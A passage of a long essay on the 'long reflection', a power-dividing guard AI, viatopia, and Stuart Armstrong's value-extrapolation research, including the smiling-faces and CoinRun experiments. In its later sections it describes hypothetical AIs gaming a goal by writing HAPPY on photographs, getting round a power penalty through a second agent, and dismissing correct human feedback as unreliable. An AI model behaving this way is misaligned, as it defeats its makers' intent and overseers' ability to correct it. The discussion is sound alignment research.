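The guard could also enforce limits on some kinds of power by counting. For example, it might stop any group from controlling more than a fifth of the world's computers. MacAskill worries that resources in space could also give one group too much power. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed that energy first could outgrow all the others without going to war. He suggests that restrictions on such claims might take effect only once the space economy reached 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's.

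Limits on population are harder to defend. In his book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill said that international rules might be needed to stop any country from becoming too populous, just as antitrust law stops a company from dominating a market. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that the United States and its close allies could perhaps conquer the world already, so the US might have to stop immigration at once. The post adds that antitrust law doesn't forbid monopolies. A company may become one by making a better product, as long as it doesn't use unfair methods. A guard that followed antitrust law more closely would need to know which ways of growing are fair.

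MacAskill wants several centres of power partly because, as he told the podcast host Wiblin in February 2026, any single ruler probably has the wrong moral views, even after reflection, and is less likely to reflect well without equals to argue with. A serious argument for concentrating power is that if any of many groups could cause a catastrophe, each additional group adds to the danger. MacAskill thinks a coalition of democracies would be safer than one country. To use invented figures, if each of five democracies had an independent 20 per cent chance of turning authoritarian, all five would do so about once in 3,000 cases. The chances would not be independent if all five governments took advice from the same AI.

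The guard can protect several centres without ranking them, but it must decide what each may do to its own people. One might keep slaves, or forbid its children to hear about the others. A right to leave would help, and it would also provide evidence about which societies people prefer, though this evidence can mislead. In an example from *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, one society raises many children, while a slightly happier one raises none. If the children move to the childless society when they grow up, it looks better, even though it couldn't survive without the other.

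People might not need an AI for all the work of keeping the future open. Courts and treaties can do some of it, and judges and diplomats can change their minds. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, argues that anyone who values cultural diversity should think about institutions that prevent empire and sustain diversity, and complains that MacAskill shows no interest in them.

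The rule protecting free debate may be the hardest to enforce neutrally. A guard could keep communication lines open and stop governments from jailing their critics. But MacAskill also wants to discourage lying, bullshitting and brainwashing, especially by people in power, and a guard enforcing that would need to recognise manipulation. Explicit lies may not be the main problem. Researchers can rerun an analysis until they get the result they want, or avoid a question because they could lose friends over the answer. A machine could hardly forbid this without policing what people think.

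The guard would need very little moral knowledge to stop a company from claiming the sun, or to strike down a law with no expiry date. A clever faction would avoid such clear cases and propose something the rules don't settle.

### A permanent ban on permanence

A guard that enforced these rules for 10,000 years would itself be a permanent institution. It would stop people from founding a society that could never change, and it would stop their descendants too.

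Hanson thinks the long reflection could become permanent. In his view, preventing all practically irreversible change would require far stronger and more intrusive coordination between governments than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and this would amount to a "world government". People would get used to a static world of debate, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

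In a comment on Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord called part of this a straw man, saying that neither he nor MacAskill had proposed a ban on all new technology. They were concerned with radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy. A narrower ban would be much less intrusive, but people would still need some way to end it.

One compromise would let people lift the restrictions by winning two-thirds of the vote twice, 50 years apart. A faction would have to hold its majority for two generations, and voters who regretted the first result could reverse it in the second vote. Requiring only one simple majority might keep the future open only until the first bad year, while restrictions that no majority could lift would lock openness in. People could choose the threshold and the interval by weighing these dangers, without foreseeing any particular proposal.

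MacAskill accepts that some lock-in may be unavoidable, and in that case he would push towards open-minded, exploratory values rather than narrow, unreflective ones. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes him on this and criticises him for giving too little weight to conscience. Someone whose conscience forbids them to treat their faith as an open question wouldn't regard moral exploration as neutral. Under the guard's rules, their community could keep its faith for a thousand years if it persuaded each new generation, but it could not bind that generation in advance. That restriction seems mild to people who value open debate, but it may seem much harsher to people who think they already have the truth.

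### Viatopia

MacAskill now describes the aim more broadly. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines viatopia as a halfway stage in which society is on track for a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. The long reflection is one proposal for such a stage. MacAskill compares viatopia to a good education, which keeps a teenager's options open before they know what they want to do.

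MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it, but many past utopias now look like nightmares. "Protopians" solve the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks this is not enough when many huge problems arrive at once, because people need some way to decide which matter most. They might have to choose between speeding up AI to cure disease and slowing it down so that people can become wiser first.

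His provisional list of what a viatopia needs begins with things that would be useful whatever people wanted: material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, gains from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that help a society choose its direction. It should preserve a wide variety of possible futures, encourage people to reflect on their values, let better arguments win over time, and be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

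A population engineered to be content could be rich, peaceful, scientifically advanced and safe, which is everything on the first part of the list. It might fail only on whether people still had the ability and motivation to reflect. A guard could test for this to some extent by seeing whether people ever changed their minds. The requirement that better arguments win is harder to check, because the guard would have to know which arguments were better. It could check instead that people hear both sides, but the wrong side can win even a perfectly fair debate.

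The definition also makes a viatopia hard to identify. Whether a society is on track depends on where it will end up, so a guard with no idea of the destination has to rely on the list. But MacAskill says the list is meant to illustrate viatopia, not to define it.

### A process that keeps itself going

An older idea uses basins of attraction to explain why people might aim for a process instead of a destination. A basin of attraction is a set of states that a system tends not to leave once it has entered, as a marble tends to stay in a bowl. Extinction is one such basin. People can predict that an extinct humanity will stay extinct, even though they can rarely plan in detail more than about 20 years ahead and can foresee hardly anything else beyond a thousand years.

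A world that makes decisions well could continue to do so. It would want its successors to decide at least as well as it did, so it would repair its own institutions and avoid traps. If it began with good enough values and habits of thought, it would eventually reach something great. This has been called the "basin of good reflective governance". Reflection might continue forever in this basin, with people taking up new questions as they arose.

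The author warns that other basins would look similar from inside. A thoughtful AI that wanted only paperclips would also protect its ability to reflect, and so would a dictatorship that reflected carefully but missed what was valuable. Both would be stable and would pass their mistakes on to their successors. So a guard can't conclude that a society's future is good just because the society studies and improves itself.

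Nobody knows exactly which ingredients the good basin needs. The author worries more about leaving one out than about including too many, because good reflection can later discard what it doesn't need, although a "cancerous" ingredient could distort the rest. The author therefore advises against committing to any particular process yet. People could spread habits that seem helpful in any case, such as truth-seeking, cooperation and sincerity, and study what good reflective governance would require.

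MacAskill is somewhat more optimistic about how large the target is. He expects that a slightly wrong method of moral reasoning might correct itself, whereas a slightly wrong moral view would more likely persist. This is a reason to start a process rather than choose an outcome. But some flaws in a method can shield it from criticism, for example if people listen only to those who already agree with them.

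### How the reflection could go wrong

Dai fears that a movement like China's Cultural Revolution could break out while humanity is holding off on building AGI. During that revolution, which began in 1966, Mao Zedong's followers persecuted people they considered its enemies. Someone who discussed this with Dai thought another such movement was likely at some point, but expected its effects to fade and long-term trends, such as the decline of slavery, to resume. Dai answered that the movement's supporters would be tempted to build AGI at once, despite the danger, and lock in their values before the fervour passed. New technologies might also keep such movements from fading as they used to.

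A strong objection to relying on long-term moral progress is that a faction controlling a superintelligence could make recovery impossible within a year. If people can recover, even ten years of collective fanaticism does limited damage over 10,000 years. Requiring two votes 50 years apart would help, provided that the faction couldn't ignore the guard.

In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai argues that people need more than time to think, because they are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy and don't realise how bad they are. They also care about status far more than they admit and are easy to manipulate. Dai still has hope because humanity has made moral progress despite these flaws, for reasons nobody fully understands, and that progress might continue if nobody gains the power to derail it permanently.

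Ord largely agreed, and said he saw Dai's proposal and his own as parts of the same thing. They disagreed more about the order. Ord would reduce the immediate risks first and then reflect, for thousands of years if possible. He expects traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them, and would not give the process a formal structure, since philosophers managed without one for 3,000 years. Dai doubts that humanity could be secure at the start, because its own flaws might misdirect the process or make people overconfident enough to end it early. A guard might be more useful if Dai is right, but the people who designed it would have the same flaws.

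The order in which people meet arguments could also affect what a person or a whole society concludes. A commenter on Dai's essay asked whether someone should begin with world history, Western philosophy, Eastern philosophy or online essays, since everything they learn changes how they understand the next thing. Several independent societies could help test how much the order matters. If they began with different books and reached the same conclusion, the order probably mattered less. If they disagreed, people would at least know that their own conclusions depended partly on chance. But the societies would have to stay fairly separate for the test to work, which would prevent them from correcting one another.

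Experience may matter as much as argument. The same commenter imagined a student who is sure she wants to be a doctor, trains for ten years, and finds within a month that she hates the job. She can change careers, but people who filled the universe with machinery for producing pleasure, because they were sure they valued happiness, could not reverse their choice. Trying things on a small scale first would catch some of these mistakes, though a society of billions may work differently from one of a few thousand.

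A peaceful reflection might weaken people's judgment in other ways. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that bad reasoning leads to failure in war, trade and engineering. Without those tests, ideas might spread because they flatter people or help them win status. If the economy also stopped growing, people could gain only at one another's expense, and would have a reason to disguise their demands as moral claims. The post admits that it criticizes a harsh version of the proposal. Ord's version would let science and much of technology continue, so people would still discover many of their mistakes in practice. But a mistaken theory of what makes life valuable might never fail as visibly as a badly designed bridge.

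Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, argued that people might have to make some of the decisions they were supposed to postpone before they could even begin to reflect. They might need a world government to remove the danger of nuclear war, and they might first alter their own minds to think well enough. If they reached safety by creating and destroying trillions of conscious AIs, they would also have a motive to conclude that AIs don't matter, much as Aristotle had a motive to defend slavery. This objection is particularly serious for the two-stage strategy, since a pivotal act is a huge decision that people make before they reflect.

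Stocker also doubts that 500 generations would give up their own interests for distant descendants. Any group that expected a large reward for settling the galaxy first would be tempted to break the agreement, and others who expected this would have less reason to keep it. He concludes that people would need authoritarian institutions to enforce the agreement. A guard that only stopped launches and inspected large computers might enforce it with less interference in ordinary life, but it would still have to be stronger than everyone who wanted to leave.

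His last objection is that there may be no single best way to live for people to find. Athens and Sparta each had virtues, and no city could have had all of them. People might reflect for 10,000 years and still face several good ways to live that exclude one another. That would be disappointing only if the aim were one plan for everybody. It would be very useful to learn that several ways of life were equally good before anyone imposed one of them on the universe.

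### How much risk is worth taking

Whether people should wait depends on how much they would learn and how likely someone is to take over the process in the meantime. Suppose a decision now has a 60 per cent chance (*n*) of being right, a decision after an honest reflection has a 90 per cent chance (*r*), and a faction has some chance (*c*) of capturing the reflection before it ends. A right decision counts as 1 and an honest mistake as 0.

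If capture is also worth 0, waiting is better when:

(1 − *c*) × *r* > *n*, so *c* < (*r* − *n*) / *r* = 0.3 / 0.9, or one third.

If capture is as bad as success is good, it counts as −1, and waiting is better when:

The condition (1 − *c*) × *r* − *c* > *n* holds when *c* < (*r* − *n*) / (*r* + 1). With *r* = 0.9 and *n* = 0.6, *c* must be below 0.3 / 1.9, or about 16 per cent.

These limits cover the total risk over the whole reflection. Over 10,000 years, they allow a steady risk of only about 0.4 per cent per century in the first case and 0.17 per cent in the second. If the risk were 1 per cent per century, people would have to finish within about 4,000 years in the first case and 1,700 years in the second.

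The results also depend on how much reflection helps. If it raised the chance of a right decision to only 70 per cent, the limits would fall to about 14 and 6 per cent. If most of the learning happened in the first few centuries, the remaining thousands of years would add a lot of risk for little benefit.

The calculation overstates the case for deciding now in one respect, because a faction could capture that decision too. If the chance of capture were 10 per cent, and a captured decision had no value, an immediate decision would turn out right only 54 per cent of the time. Waiting would then be better as long as its own risk stayed below 40 per cent. A guard that kept power divided could therefore be valuable even if it had no information about the right answer, because it would lower *c*, while *r* would still depend on the people doing the thinking.

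### An extra year or two

The slowdown that AI companies have discussed is far shorter than a long reflection. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in September 2026 that companies must improve their models more slowly, though his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* says that progress would still seem fast. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thought that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used it to advance alignment. He proposed permanent outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian countries. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reported that the heads of the rival developers OpenAI and Google DeepMind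 supported the general direction.

Two years is one five-thousandth of the reflection MacAskill imagined. If waiting two years raised the chance of a right decision about the future from 60 to 61 per cent, then by the same formulas the delay would be worthwhile only if the extra risk of capture was below 1.6 per cent, or 0.6 per cent if capture is as bad as success is good. But Amodei wants the time mainly for technical safety work, which could reduce the chance of losing everything. His proposal corresponds to the technical part of MIRI's quiet period and would leave almost all of the moral part undone.

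In November 2026 Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with a more specific commitment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he said he should have written 85 instead of 50. Amodei did call the waiting period a first small step and an experiment.

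Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argued on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small would take many years. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so the two countries would probably have to reach an agreement. The group would pause research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first.

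MacAskill sees some hope for an agreement, because leaders already in power have little to gain from an economy that doubles every six months. He also warns that the alternative is dangerous. One country could build a large lead and then slow down safely, but it might end up with the sort of concentrated power that the guard's rules forbid.

Developers have begun to write such rules for their models. Under the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, its Claude models should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. They should judge legitimacy by whether the process is fair, the power remains accountable, and people are acting openly. When working autonomously, they should consider pausing for human confirmation before taking a potentially destructive action. OpenAI's Model Spec prohibits using the company's models to undermine human autonomy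 or erode participation in civic life.

Like the rules for a guard, these principles depend on judgment. A model could recognise the danger if a general asked for help arresting the parliament. It would have more trouble judging a request from a popular government that had won a fair vote, published its plans, and wanted help building an AI to carry out the voters' wishes forever. MacAskill expects companies to prefer models that make predictable moral judgments and stay close to the status quo. He suggests that if several countries wrote an AI's constitution together, each would want a clause against helping any of the other countries' leaders seize power, since none could be sure which government would turn authoritarian first.

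## Value extrapolation

Armstrong thinks that in most alignment problems, people state a goal in concepts that fit the world they know, and then the world changes or the AI comes to understand it differently. For example, a guard that enforces fair votes can easily tell who counts as a voter while every voter is one person with one body, but this becomes much harder once some voters are copies of the same man. Armstrong wants AIs to be able to carry the old concept over to the new situation, a skill he calls concept extrapolation. Value extrapolation is the same skill applied to the concepts that people's values rest on. If engineers could give a limited AI this skill, premise 5 of the argument about lock-in would fail, because the AI could get the knowledge it lacks by extending the values it had already learned.

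### How a goal comes apart

The proposal works like this:

1. Engineers give an AI a goal, using examples from a limited range of situations.
2. The world changes, or the AI learns more about it, and features that always went together come apart.
3. The AI works out several goals that all fit the original examples.
4. It chooses one of these goals, asks people which they meant, or acts cautiously by doing reasonably well at all of them.

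Model splintering, which ruined the goal of the AI that made teddy bears, happens at step 2. It also happened when engineers trained a system to find collapsed lungs on X-rays. The system seemed to do well, but it was really detecting chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition, so it was least useful for patients who hadn't been treated yet. Armstrong would have such a system produce both a collapsed-lung detector and a chest-drain detector, then ask the engineers which one they wanted.

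An AI usually becomes more capable by improving its picture of the world, so a more capable AI will keep reaching step 2. On AXRP, Armstrong said that if an AI's goals stay the same while its picture improves, things will go "hideously wrong".

Some concepts survive a change of theory better than others. Energy meant something slightly different after Einstein, but physicists had only one sensible way to carry the concept over. Temperature split into two concepts, a physical quantity and the feeling that today is hot. The ancient Greek idea of air as an element has no real successor, although stones still sink in water, as the theory of elements predicted.

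Moral concepts are often more like temperature. In the slides for a talk, *“Generalised” models*, Armstrong gives the example of a Croatian in the 1980s who is both a communist and a Yugoslav nationalist. Within about ten years, Yugoslavia had broken up and its communist party had collapsed. This person was strongly loyal to both causes but had never had to decide which came first.

Armstrong regards equality before the law as a success. People's feelings about fairness are so inconsistent that a storyteller can make almost any behaviour seem fair, yet societies developed a quite simple principle from them. If they started again from the same feelings, they might reach a different one. It has also helped that only one human species survives. If many Neanderthals still lived among us and cared nothing for some of the things we value, human rights would be much harder to define.

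### The mathematics

Armstrong began to formalise all this in *Technical model refinement formalism*. He continued in *Generalised models*, a series of posts that uses category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures through the translations between them. A model *M* = {*F*, *E*, *Q*} has three parts:

- *F* is a set of features. For a gas, these might be its pressure, volume, temperature and amount.
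- *E* is the set of environments, or combinations of features, in which the model is meant to hold.
- *Q* is a probability distribution, which gives the chance of some features when others are known. The gas laws do this for a gas.

Suppose a chemist then accounts for the space that the molecules themselves fill, which differs from one gas to another. Her new model *M*′ includes this space as an extra feature. A translation *q* turns each situation in *M*′ into one in *M* by dropping that feature, so a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen both become a litre of gas. *M*′ is a refinement of *M* if it covers everything *M* covered and is better by some standard, such as accuracy.

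Now let *R* be a goal that gives a score to each situation in the old model. A new version of the goal, *R*′, has to satisfy:

*R*′(*e*′) = *R*(*q*(*e*′))

for every new situation *e*′ that has a counterpart in the old model. In other words, it must keep the old scores wherever there were any. It can give any score at all to the remaining situations. The goal splinters when two simple versions both keep the old scores but clearly disagree about the rest. Armstrong hasn't fixed what counts as simple or how large the disagreement must be, so a goal can splinter a little or a lot.

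The formalism can describe almost any change of model, including a new theory of physics. It is so general that Armstrong can easily construct toy worlds in which extrapolation succeeds and others in which it is hopeless. He told AXRP he didn't know whether the formalism would be useful except as an aid to thinking.

### The smiling face marked "SAD"

Engineers show an AI photographs of smiling people with the word HAPPY written across them, and of unsmiling people with the word SAD. Then they give it a smiling face marked SAD. Its answer will depend on whether it has learned to recognise emotions or to read text. Neither is clearly a mistake, since the engineers might have wanted either. If they wanted the AI to make people happy, but it learned to read text and can write on the photographs, it could score very well by writing HAPPY on all of them.

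Four yes-or-no rules fit the original photographs:

| Photograph | Read the text | Read the face | Require both | Accept either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAPPY, smiling | Happy | Happy | Happy | Happy |
| SAD, unsmiling | Sad | Sad | Sad | Sad |
| HAPPY, unsmiling | Happy | Sad | Sad | Happy |
| SAD, smiling | Sad | Happy | Sad | Happy |

The number of rules that fit the training data grows very quickly with the number of features. If *n* two-valued features always went together in training, the data give the answer for only two of the 2^*n* possible combinations. That leaves 2^(2^*n* − 2) possible rules, which is 64 for three features and more than a billion for five.

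Even a picture much simpler than a photograph has far more than five features. Armstrong describes a task in which each image shows two digits, one above the other. Either both are zeros and the image is labelled "zero", or both are ones and it is labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve in each digit is also a feature that a computer could use to tell the images apart.

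The AI can use further, unlabelled images to learn which features matter. If many of them have a 0 above a 1, the top digit no longer predicts the bottom one, and the AI should consider a goal based on each. If instead the left half of a digit no longer predicts the right half, it should consider different goals. It doesn't have to list every rule that fits the original images, only the ones that give different answers in new situations. Armstrong said this seemed obvious afterwards, but he had never thought of it that way before trying the experiment.

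### Contentment and self-direction

Suppose engineers teach a guard what a good life is by showing it a million lives that people admired and a million that they pitied. In nearly all of these examples, the people who said they were content also had a good deal of say in how they lived, and the people who had no say were miserable. Then technicians propose the society of engineered contentment, where people are content but don't direct their own lives. At least two goals fit the guard's examples, that people should be content and that they should direct their own lives, and this society meets only the first.

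The guard can detect this split without knowing which goal is right, so it could warn people before they altered anyone's brain.

Somebody must then choose between the two standards. The engineers with the photographs can do this easily because they know whether they wanted a face reader or a text reader. The guard's question is harder, because people who have the facts still disagree about whether contentment is enough. Most people may choose self-direction if the guard asks before the engineering, but everyone will choose contentment if it asks afterwards. Value extrapolation makes the hidden choice visible, but the guard must still recognise a good future to choose correctly.

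Armstrong sees asking humans as a stopgap for systems much less intelligent than people, though he says others wrongly assume his approach relies on it. He would eventually use some idealised form of human feedback, or caution. He thinks most of the difficulty is in getting the right goal onto the AI's list of possible goals. An AI that has learned from videos of happy people might fill the universe with such videos, but he thinks its makers are nearly safe if it is also considering actual happy people as the goal. He believes but hasn't proved that an AI with a good picture of the world would easily find this second goal, since happy people explain the videos far better than stock prices or the moons of Jupiter do.

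That reply is fair for the videos, because almost everyone would choose the people. It is much less reassuring for contentment, because people still disagree even though both goals are already on the list.

Asking may also be harder than it sounds. One commenter, who liked the general approach, pointed out that engineers can show somebody two pictures, but the diverging concepts inside an advanced AI may be too complicated for anyone to understand. The engineers could let the AI work out how to ask the question, but they would then be relying on the same motives they were trying to check.

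An AI can also miss a split by updating in small steps. Suppose its first camera is too poor to show faces, so it learns to read the text and carries that goal into the wider world. When it gets a better camera, "read the text" still seems the natural goal, and it misses the ambiguity. If it had looked at the original photographs again with the better camera, it would have seen that the faces fitted just as well. Armstrong therefore advises comparing each new model directly with the original training examples.

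This could help with the city that approved one mild drug after another. A guard that revised its idea of a good life after each dose would find little wrong with the next, while one that kept returning to its original examples would detect how far the city had moved. But those examples would contain its builders' opinions. After 4,000 years of reflection, the guard might treat real moral progress as a warning sign, much as a guard with examples from Aristotle's time might object to a city without slaves.

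### What caution costs

When the AI can't tell which goal is right, Armstrong suggests it could pursue a cautious mixture. One version adds the logarithms of the scores:

*R* = log(*R*₁) + log(*R*₂)

A logarithm rises ever more slowly, so each extra unit of a goal counts for less than the last. Suppose the AI has a million units of resources, and that it takes one unit to make a video of a happy person and 1,000 to make a happy person. An AI that added up the number of videos and people would make a million videos and no people. If it added up the logarithms of the two numbers instead, it would do best by using half its resources on each, which gives 500,000 pointless videos and 500 happy people.

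Most people have no idea how many lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth. But as Armstrong points out, hardly any answer would lead to a world without art or a world without people. He thinks a wide range of compromises would similarly be very good. However, a compromise sacrifices more as the list of goals grows. If ten goals each need separate resources and split the total equally, the right one gets only a tenth.

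Contentment and self-direction compete within the same lives. Here are invented scores for three societies, one of which gives every child a lifelong adviser who is very hard to disagree with. Adding logarithms ranks the societies in the same order as multiplying the scores:

| Society | Contentment | Self-direction | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free and varied | 60 | 70 | 4,200 |
| Lifelong advisers | 80 | 40 | 3,200 |
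| Engineered contentment | 90 | 2 | 180 |

The mixture ranks engineered contentment clearly last, even though nobody has decided which goal is right. This is a considerable success for a method that needs no theory of the good life. The other two societies score closer together, and their order depends on how the engineers build the scales. If they put the zero for self-direction 100 points lower, the three products become 10,200, 11,200 and 9,180, and the society with advisers ranks first. Someone has to decide what zero self-direction means, which is partly a value judgment.

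The method also lets a near-zero score on any one goal drag down the total, so a silly goal on the list could block a good future. Armstrong accepts that caution fails when goals are direct opposites. An AI can easily make both paperclips and happy people, but there is no sensible compromise between promoting extreme suffering and preventing it.

He also considered having the AI prefer worlds that resemble its training examples. This would discourage it from replacing people with cheerful robots, which the examples did not include. But he thought the rule was almost certainly too restrictive, because it would penalise any human who differed from the people in the examples. A guard that followed it would try to keep humanity much as it was when the engineers collected their data.

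### Faces and coins

Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman founded Aligned AI, a company in Oxford, to turn these ideas into software. According to the EA Forum's *Aligned AI*, it is a benefit corporation that launched in February 2022. That July, Armstrong announced a benchmark that uses the smiling faces. An algorithm receives labelled photographs in which the face and the text always agree, and unlabelled ones in which they sometimes conflict. It has to produce one classifier for faces and one for text without being told what either feature is.

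The final test uses equal numbers of the four combinations. An algorithm that learned only to read the text, and gave the same answer for the face, would be right about all the text and half the faces. Its average would be 75 per cent, so only higher scores are impressive.

The task gets harder as conflicting photographs become rarer. When they made up 10 per cent of the unlabelled set, Aligned AI's method scored 92.5 per cent. Its score averaged 90.3 per cent as their share varied from zero to 30 per cent. The company compared its method with DivDis, an earlier algorithm that tends to work best when about half the photographs conflict.

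*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) explains how DivDis and a similar method by Teney and colleagues find several rules in the same data. DivDis trains one network with several outputs and penalises them for giving overlapping information about the unlabelled examples. Teney and colleagues instead trained separate models and penalised them for relying on the same features. In both methods, someone or something then has to pick the most suitable rule.

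One commenter thought the faces task was a matter of sorting. An algorithm could put the photographs into four piles, find the two that matched the labelled examples, and build both classifiers from those. If this simple method did badly, the commenter added, that might mean an AI ready for every possible split would need more than two classifiers. A guard would have the further difficulty that no existing society has engineered contentment, whereas ten per cent of the photographs showed the conflict. Aligned AI said it ultimately wanted to detect a split from a single image, or even from one the AI had only predicted. A guard would need to do this, because it has to object before anyone builds the society.

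The later test used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent runs past monsters and lava to collect a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents trained on levels with the coin always at the right-hand end learned to run to the right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it.

Armstrong and colleagues gave this problem to their program, ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation"). After ordinary training, ACE explored 50 new levels in which the coin could be anywhere, without receiving rewards. It compared what it saw with its training and produced two possible goals, which turned out to be reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A cautious version of ACE pursued the average of the two. For another version, a person looked at two pictures and chose the one that showed success. The agent then trained for 100,000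 steps with the chosen goal as its reward.

The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 levels. For comparison, they included a simple agent that always moved right, sometimes jumping:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Lead over the simple agent |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agent | 55.50% | |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| ACE, pursuing both goals | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
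| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

Armstrong and colleagues call the last result a more than fourfold improvement because they count only how far each agent outperformed the simple agent. A plainer measure is how often each agent missed the coin, which was in 28 per cent of levels for ACE and 41 per cent for the standard agent. ACE's behaviour is better evidence than its score. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall forever while the coin lay behind it, but ACE turned round and went back.

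The result shows that an agent can find the intended goal without new rewards, at least when there are two likely goals and a person can tell them apart at a glance. But ACE is proprietary, and the paper gives few details of how it finds the two goals, so outsiders can't easily judge how widely the method would work. The paper also mentions that when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested many methods for helping image classifiers cope with unfamiliar data, the methods hardly beat ordinary training, which is a reason for caution about the whole field.

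More varied training is a simpler remedy. In one experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), researchers placed the coin at random within the last fifth of each level, and the agent learned to find it anywhere. This works if engineers know which feature to vary. They could describe engineered contentment, as novelists have, and add the descriptions to a guard's training examples, but they would have to decide whether to label it a good life.

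These experiments are several years old, and their systems were tiny compared with current ones. Armstrong started with a theory of how alignment might work and chose pictures as the simplest case that could teach him something about it. He didn't plan to progress from pictures to superintelligence by gradual improvement. By 2026 he was calling the idea "value generalisation" and still considered it vital.

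### "Necessary and almost sufficient"

In March 2022, Armstrong wrote that Aligned AI believed solving value extrapolation was "necessary and almost sufficient for alignment". Franklin, Gorman, Armstrong and colleagues (2023) also argue in *Concept Extrapolation* that it is necessary, because the concepts people use shift as the world changes. *Concept extrapolation key posts* adds that training data is always insufficient.

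How much an AI needs value extrapolation depends on its job. Armstrong gives the example of a factory robot that sorts red cubes from blue eggs. If people remove every odd object before the robot sees it, the robot doesn't need a theory of what to do with a red egg. A limited AI that works in a sealed laboratory might manage in a similar way. But a guard that must judge societies nobody has yet imagined could not avoid unfamiliar cases, so the claim that value extrapolation is necessary is much stronger for the guard than for an AI that performs one pivotal act.

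The case for "almost sufficient" is that extrapolation would fix other safety methods. For example, attainable utility preservation uses a formula to penalise an AI for gaining power. Armstrong constructed, with some difficulty, a situation in which the AI could get round the formula by using a second agent. The formula matches the ordinary concept of power in familiar cases but not in this one. An AI that could extend the concept itself would recognise that having a powerful servant is a form of power. Armstrong would treat corrigibility similarly, as an extension of the idea of a well-meaning assistant.

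This argument assumes that the AI has the right concept and cares about it. Evolution shaped humans to pass on their genes, yet they now use contraception. As one critic observed, humans never had the goal of spreading their genes, so this isn't a case of extending a goal badly. An AI might likewise behave well in training for reasons unrelated to what its makers wanted, and then it would have no suitable goal to extrapolate. Armstrong has conceded that this problem may be an exception, though he suspects that a better way of specifying goals would also make it easier to solve.

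Another commenter was more hopeful, and argued that an AI that can do science must already be able to notice when two hypotheses fit the same data and design an experiment to separate them. Such an AI would consider both goals when it first saw a coin in the middle of a level, then try each or ask someone. Any AI capable enough to be very dangerous would therefore be unlikely to make this kind of mistake. Experiments may resolve the ambiguity about the coin, but they can't show whether contentment is enough for a good life. An AI able to investigate what people meant would also need a goal that led it to do so.

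Armstrong's approach might also make an AI harder to correct. He wants it to treat human feedback as evidence about values, and to trust that feedback only when it is reliable. If the AI had somehow learned people's real values, it could tell exactly when to trust feedback. But if it had them slightly wrong, it might dismiss a correct objection as unreliable. Christiano compared this danger to walking on a balance beam.

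### How would anyone know it worked?

When Armstrong announced the company, a commenter asked how he would know he had solved the problem. He replied that he would look at the inner workings of the algorithm and prove theorems about it, and not rely on its behaviour alone. The commenter asked what those inner workings should be like, and Armstrong compared the question to asking NASA in 1968 how it would know that it could land people on the moon. NASA hadn't yet done so, but it had solved many related problems and had good reasons to trust its plan. He said he would be confident in value extrapolation if, for example:

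- It worked wherever people could test it fully. An AI might successfully run a school from a list of human moral principles.
- It worked on the parts of harder situations that people could test.
- Researchers had models of how it behaves in extreme situations, with strong arguments that the models are right.
- They understood the theory much better than they do now.
- They had tried hard to break it and failed.
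- They had looked inside the AI and found what they expected.

The commenter thought alignment researchers already wanted most of this, and Armstrong agreed that the list wasn't very novel. The commenter was more interested in the models of extreme situations, but doubted that anyone could produce them, since predicting how an AI extends its values seemed about as hard as understanding how machines generalise at all.

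The comparison with the moon landing is helpful up to a point. NASA's engineers had never landed people there, but they knew the strength of lunar gravity, and everyone agreed on what a safe landing was. If an AI ran a school well, that would show it could apply familiar principles to familiar children. It would be weak evidence of how the AI would handle a society of imperfect copies, because there is no agreement on what success would be for such a society.

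Armstrong thinks human values have no true essence to find, so he admits that no theory can prove alignment must work. He adds that nobody can prove it must fail either, because there is no ideal for it to fall short of.

### The bank balance and the blockchain

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pressed Armstrong on how many goals would fit the same data. The blockchain, the record of all Bitcoin transactions, keeps getting longer. So almost every day the world is in a state that nobody has seen before, and an AI could in theory extend any goal in a new way. Suppose Filan has always wanted his bank balance to be high. That fits the goals "keep it high" and "keep it high until the blockchain reaches a certain length, then keep it low" equally well.

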